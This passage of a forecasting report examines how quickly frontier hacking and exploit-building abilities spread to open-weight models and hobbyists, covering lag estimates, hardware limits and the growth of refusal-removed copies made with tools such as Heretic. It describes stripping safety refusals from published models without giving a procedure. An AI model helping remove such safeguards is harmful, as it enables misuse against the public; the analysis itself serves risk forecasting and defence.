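| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The longest estimate for this one model is twice the shortest. Lags also tend to be longer on benchmarks whose questions are private. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. A plausible reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily for the public tests.

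Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the lag differently. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and calculated how long ago a closed model had first surpassed it. The average was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch ignored closed models' leads that were too small to be statistically clear. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

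A lag measured this way grows between open-model releases. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by the stricter rule the lag was at least five months on the day of release. If no better open model had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have been more than six months. Release-day figures like those in the table are therefore usually lower than a daily average would be.

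The newest estimate for hacking, from Barry's October 2026 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Other models trail further. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag in overall ability for a leading Chinese open model tested in April. Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, a reasonable starting range for a forecast. The true gap may be longer, since closed developers don't always release their best models.

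### From published weights to a modified copy

Once a model's weights are public, removing its refusals adds very little delay. The startup Abliteration was selling access to an edited GLM-5.3 three days after the weights came out. In May 2026, hleszek, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, wrote that anyone who waits a few days after a release will find a version made with Heretic. Another commenter, jakkos, replied that every such model they had tried was worse than the original and still refused many unsafe requests or answered them with rubbish.

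Both may be right, because the first copy to appear isn't necessarily a good one. The online catalogue of abliterated models mentioned earlier tracks how quickly producers react to new releases, which is better evidence than anecdotes. But a forecaster also needs to know when the first copy with most refusals removed and no serious damage appeared, which requires testing the models.

Akersten argued that developers now train models to resist abliteration by spreading refusals across more of the network. Young's comparison gives little support for this as a general trend. If training that resists tampering started to work, the delay before hobbyists could remove a new model's refusals might grow from days to months, and forecasters would need to account for it.

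### When will it run at home?

Many people can download a large model but can't run it. *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum memory for GLM-5.3, about nine times the 24 gigabytes on a high-end gaming card. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it would still take up about 160 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

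The largest models are moving further out of hobbyists' reach. Longpre and colleagues found that the average downloaded model had 17 times as many weights in 2025 as in 2020. NDTV reported that Alibaba planned to publish the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen3.8 Max. At 4 bits each, they would take up 1,200 gigabytes.

Small models are also improving, however. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year. A capability therefore often reaches home computers through a smaller model released later than the one that first made it openly available.

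People who rent hardware or buy access can use a capability before it runs on their own machines. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's prices and $85 with either of the Claude models that GLM-5.2 matched. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse, the run cost $1.19. A forecast should therefore specify whether "reaching hobbyists" means that they can run a model on their own machines or just that they can afford to use it.

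### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The ability to build complete software exploits is a good example because the dates of its spread in 2026 are well documented. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and, according to Fasano and colleagues, gave access only to trusted defenders.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | None |
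| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | About 4 months |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 4 to 5 months |
| 31 August | A startup sells access to an edited version | 4 to 5 months |
| 29 October | Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox security fixes into attacks | 6 to 7 months |

In the October test, GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This was a researchers' test of the model's abilities, so its date is evidence of when such use was possible but doesn't show when criminals began it.

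A forecaster who added AISI's 4 to 7 months to April would have expected an open model at this level between August and November. GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end of that range. The match is encouraging, but it is only one case, and AISI had warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

Other evidence from that summer pointed to a longer wait. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, found that the new Chinese model Kimi K3 was well below the best closed models at hacking. Vonk reports that GLM-5.2 had scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 scored 4% about ten weeks later. A score of zero gives a forecaster no trend to extend, because a model that can almost do a task gets the same score as one that is nowhere near it. Partial scores are more useful. GLM-5.2 scored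 24.4 on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, according to Z.ai's own figures, which Cornelißen lists.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same capability. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview at building complete browser exploits, but it is six to seven months behind on Barry's broader index. If that lag is measured from the August release, GLM-5.3 was about level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

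### Lags that overlap

It is tempting to estimate when a capability will reach home computers by adding up all the delays. For exploit-building, that might mean five months for open weights, a few days for editing and 12 months for consumer hardware, or about 17 months in total. This counts the first five months twice, because Epoch measures its one-year lag from the best AI systems of the time, most of which are closed. There are really two separate calculations:

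- **Rented hardware:** the date a closed model reaches the level, plus the lag to open weights, plus a few days for editing. From April 2026, this gives late August or early September, which is when it happened.
- **Home hardware:** the date a closed model reaches the level, plus up to a year for a small enough open model, plus a few days for editing. This gives April 2027 at the latest, if the pattern from 2025 still holds.

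The home estimate is much less certain because Epoch's finding is more than a year old and is about general performance. A small model could catch up on general tests long before it could build exploits.

Other steps happen at the same time. Redistributors can quantise the original model while producers are still removing its refusals. Developers can build an application around an older model and switch to a new one in an afternoon, so some applications are ready before the new model is. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing its weights. A lag measured to the release of the weights already includes that wait, so the two weeks should be added only to a lag measured to the announcement.

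Some developers keep using an old model long after better ones come out. One maker of offensive security tools in 10a Labs' 2026 study was using a version of Dolphin based on Mixtral, a model from around the start of 2024. A better model's release date is the earliest that people could use it, but many carry on with whatever already works.

### Capabilities that hobbyists can't easily add

Modifiers can remove a behaviour, such as refusal, in minutes, but they seldom add a major new ability. Cebrian studied how image handling spread through families of language models on Hugging Face. The delay between a family's first text model and its first image-and-text model ranged from about one month for Google's Gemma to about 26 months for Z.ai's GLM.

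Ordinary fine-tuning almost never turned a text model into one labelled as handling images. It did so in only 50 of 22,928 recorded cases (0.2%), and merging did so in 12 of 11,594. Among fine-tuned models that handled images, 94.5% came from a parent that already could. The three most popular parents accounted for nearly half of the recorded links between image-handling models.

The study relies on makers' labels, which are sometimes wrong, but labelling errors can't explain such a large difference. An image-and-text model needs extra components and a lot of paired training data, so hobbyists mostly wait for a developer to publish one and then modify it. It makes sense to forecast the spread of an ability like this by watching the few organisations that can afford the training, though the tools matter more for a behaviour that people can edit out cheaply.

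### How much did Heretic change?

Heretic's release is close to a natural experiment, a sudden change in one thing that lets researchers compare what happened before and after. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

| Originals over 4.5 months | Approximate number |
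|---|---|
| Expected at the earlier average rate | 400 |
| Published | 1,520 |
| Made with Heretic | 820 |
| Made by other means | 700 |

The last two rows assume that Heretic's 54% share of originals in early 2026 held for the whole period, which is reasonable because its share in November was 55.5%. A forecast that extended the old average would have been off by a factor of almost four.

Heretic probably didn't cause the whole increase of 1,120 models. About 155 models a month weren't labelled as made with Heretic, which was also well above the earlier average. Some of these may still have been made with it, as the metadata for many abliterated models doesn't identify a tool. Interest may have been growing anyway, and new base models gave producers more to work on. Some people who used Heretic would otherwise have made a model another way.

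The average of 89 a month may also be a poor baseline, because it hides any growth during those 22 months. In a hypothetical example, output could have risen steadily from 40 models in January 2024 to 138 in October 2025 and still averaged 89 a month. Continuing that trend would predict about 680 models over the next four and a half months, whereas the average predicts 400. The size of Heretic's apparent effect therefore depends heavily on the assumed trend.

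Deletions could also make the growth look larger than it was. 10a Labs dated models by when they were published but could find only those still online when it searched. More of the models from early 2024 may have been missing, because there had been two years in which to delete them, compared with a few weeks for those from February 2026.

Even so, the sudden jump in November 2025 is hard to explain without Heretic. The number of producers also grew faster. About 640 accounts had published an uncensored original before Heretic, an average of 29 new accounts a month, and at least 415 more did so afterwards, or about 92 a month. Heretic probably led to several hundred models that wouldn't otherwise have existed, although the data can't support a precise number.

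A forecaster in October 2025 could hardly have predicted Heretic's success from the number of existing models, but could have allowed for a new tool. Suppose they gave a 30% chance that an easier program would raise output to three times the trend over the following six months. Their average forecast would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3, or 1.6 times the trend. But output would most likely be either on trend or three times the trend, so publishing both scenarios would be more honest than publishing only the average.

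### Applications grew first

People were already building more applications with uncensored models before Heretic made such models easier to produce. New GitHub projects using them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before Heretic became popular.

10a Labs points out that this coincided with improvements to Ollama. The explanation is plausible, since a developer building an application gains more from easy installation than from having three times as many models to choose from. It also suggests that there was demand for uncensored models before Heretic increased the supply.

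The timing alone doesn't prove that Ollama caused the rise. Models were getting better during the same months, and AI coding tools were making all kinds of software easier to build. One could check by counting new GitHub projects that use ordinary models through Ollama. If those grew just as quickly, the rise would be part of a general boom in local AI and not evidence of growing demand for models without refusals.

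Heretic made it easier to produce an uncensored model, while Ollama made it easier to use one. Forecasters should therefore predict the two separately.

### Growth that levels off

Interest in any one model eventually fades. Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest model families on Hugging Face and found S-curves, in which the total rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens. A common formula for an S-curve is N = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - m))), where N is the number of models so far, K is the final total, r is the growth rate, t is time and m is the time when growth is fastest.

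For example, suppose a family grows at a speed of r = 1 per month, reaches its midpoint in month 5 and ends up with 1,000 models.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models so far | 18 | 47 | 119 | 269 | 500 | 731 | 881 |

Between months 1 and 2, the total grows by a factor of about 2.6. Extrapolating that rate gives roughly 6,000 models by month 7, almost seven times too many. The final total is hard to predict from early growth, because a family that eventually reaches 10,000 models could grow at almost the same rate in its first months.

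Laufer and colleagues' curves include every recorded kind of modification, not just refusal removal. They cover only the families that grew largest, and smaller families may have followed a different pattern. The curves also aren't evidence that refusal removal as a whole will level off soon. Producers move on to the next base model when interest in one fades, so the total can keep rising even as growth in each family levels off.

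### What to watch

The best early sign that a capability is about to spread is a result on a private test showing that an open model matches a closed one, published with the closed model's name and date. Developers also sometimes give notice of a release. Axios reported Z.ai's two-week release delay on the day the company announced GLM-5.3, and the company behind Kimi K3 said its weights would follow within 11 days. Such notice is too short for a long-range forecast, but it gives defenders some time to prepare.

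For home use, the figure to track is the least memory a model needs to reach a given score. Counting the accounts that publish their first modified model is a better way to track the spread of a method than counting models, because one person can produce dozens. A model's arrival in Ollama's library is a better sign that people will use it than its arrival on Hugging Face.

Highly visible figures, such as total uploads, are often misleading. At the peak in early 2026, people uploaded between 879 and 1,077 uncensored models a month, but originals averaged 338 a month after Heretic's release, and most of the other uploads were repackaged copies. A forecaster who counted every upload would overestimate how often people had removed refusals by a factor of about three.

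Download counts are no substitute for user counts, for the reasons given earlier, and most models have very few downloads. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the models on Hugging Face but only 2.4% of all downloads. The number of modified models could therefore rise sharply while the number of people using them barely changes.

### Three questions for forecasters

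Forecasts about hobbyists are more useful if anyone can check them later. These three could be settled with public data:

1. **Will someone publish a refusal-removed copy of the next leading model within a week?** The model would be the next one that AISI or CAISI names as the most cyber-capable with open weights, and Hugging Face's creation dates would settle the answer. Yes is very likely, given how quickly people modified GLM-5.3. A no would be a sign that the model's size or its safeguards were slowing producers down.
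2. **By 30 April 2027, will a model that fits in 24 gigabytes match GLM-5.3 at building browser exploits?** It would need to complete at least 12% of attempts on ExploitBench, under the scoring that Anthropic used. Epoch's one-year pattern suggests yes. But developers would have to fit the ability into about a ninth of the memory within eight months of GLM-5.3's release, so no seems somewhat more likely.
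3. **Will producers publish fewer new Heretic models in June 2027 than in June 2026?** The count would use the labels on model pages and leave out quantised copies. A yes would suggest that the tool's growth had levelled off or that producers had moved to another one. Somebody should save the list for June 2026 now, because models deleted before the comparison would make the earlier month look quieter than it was.
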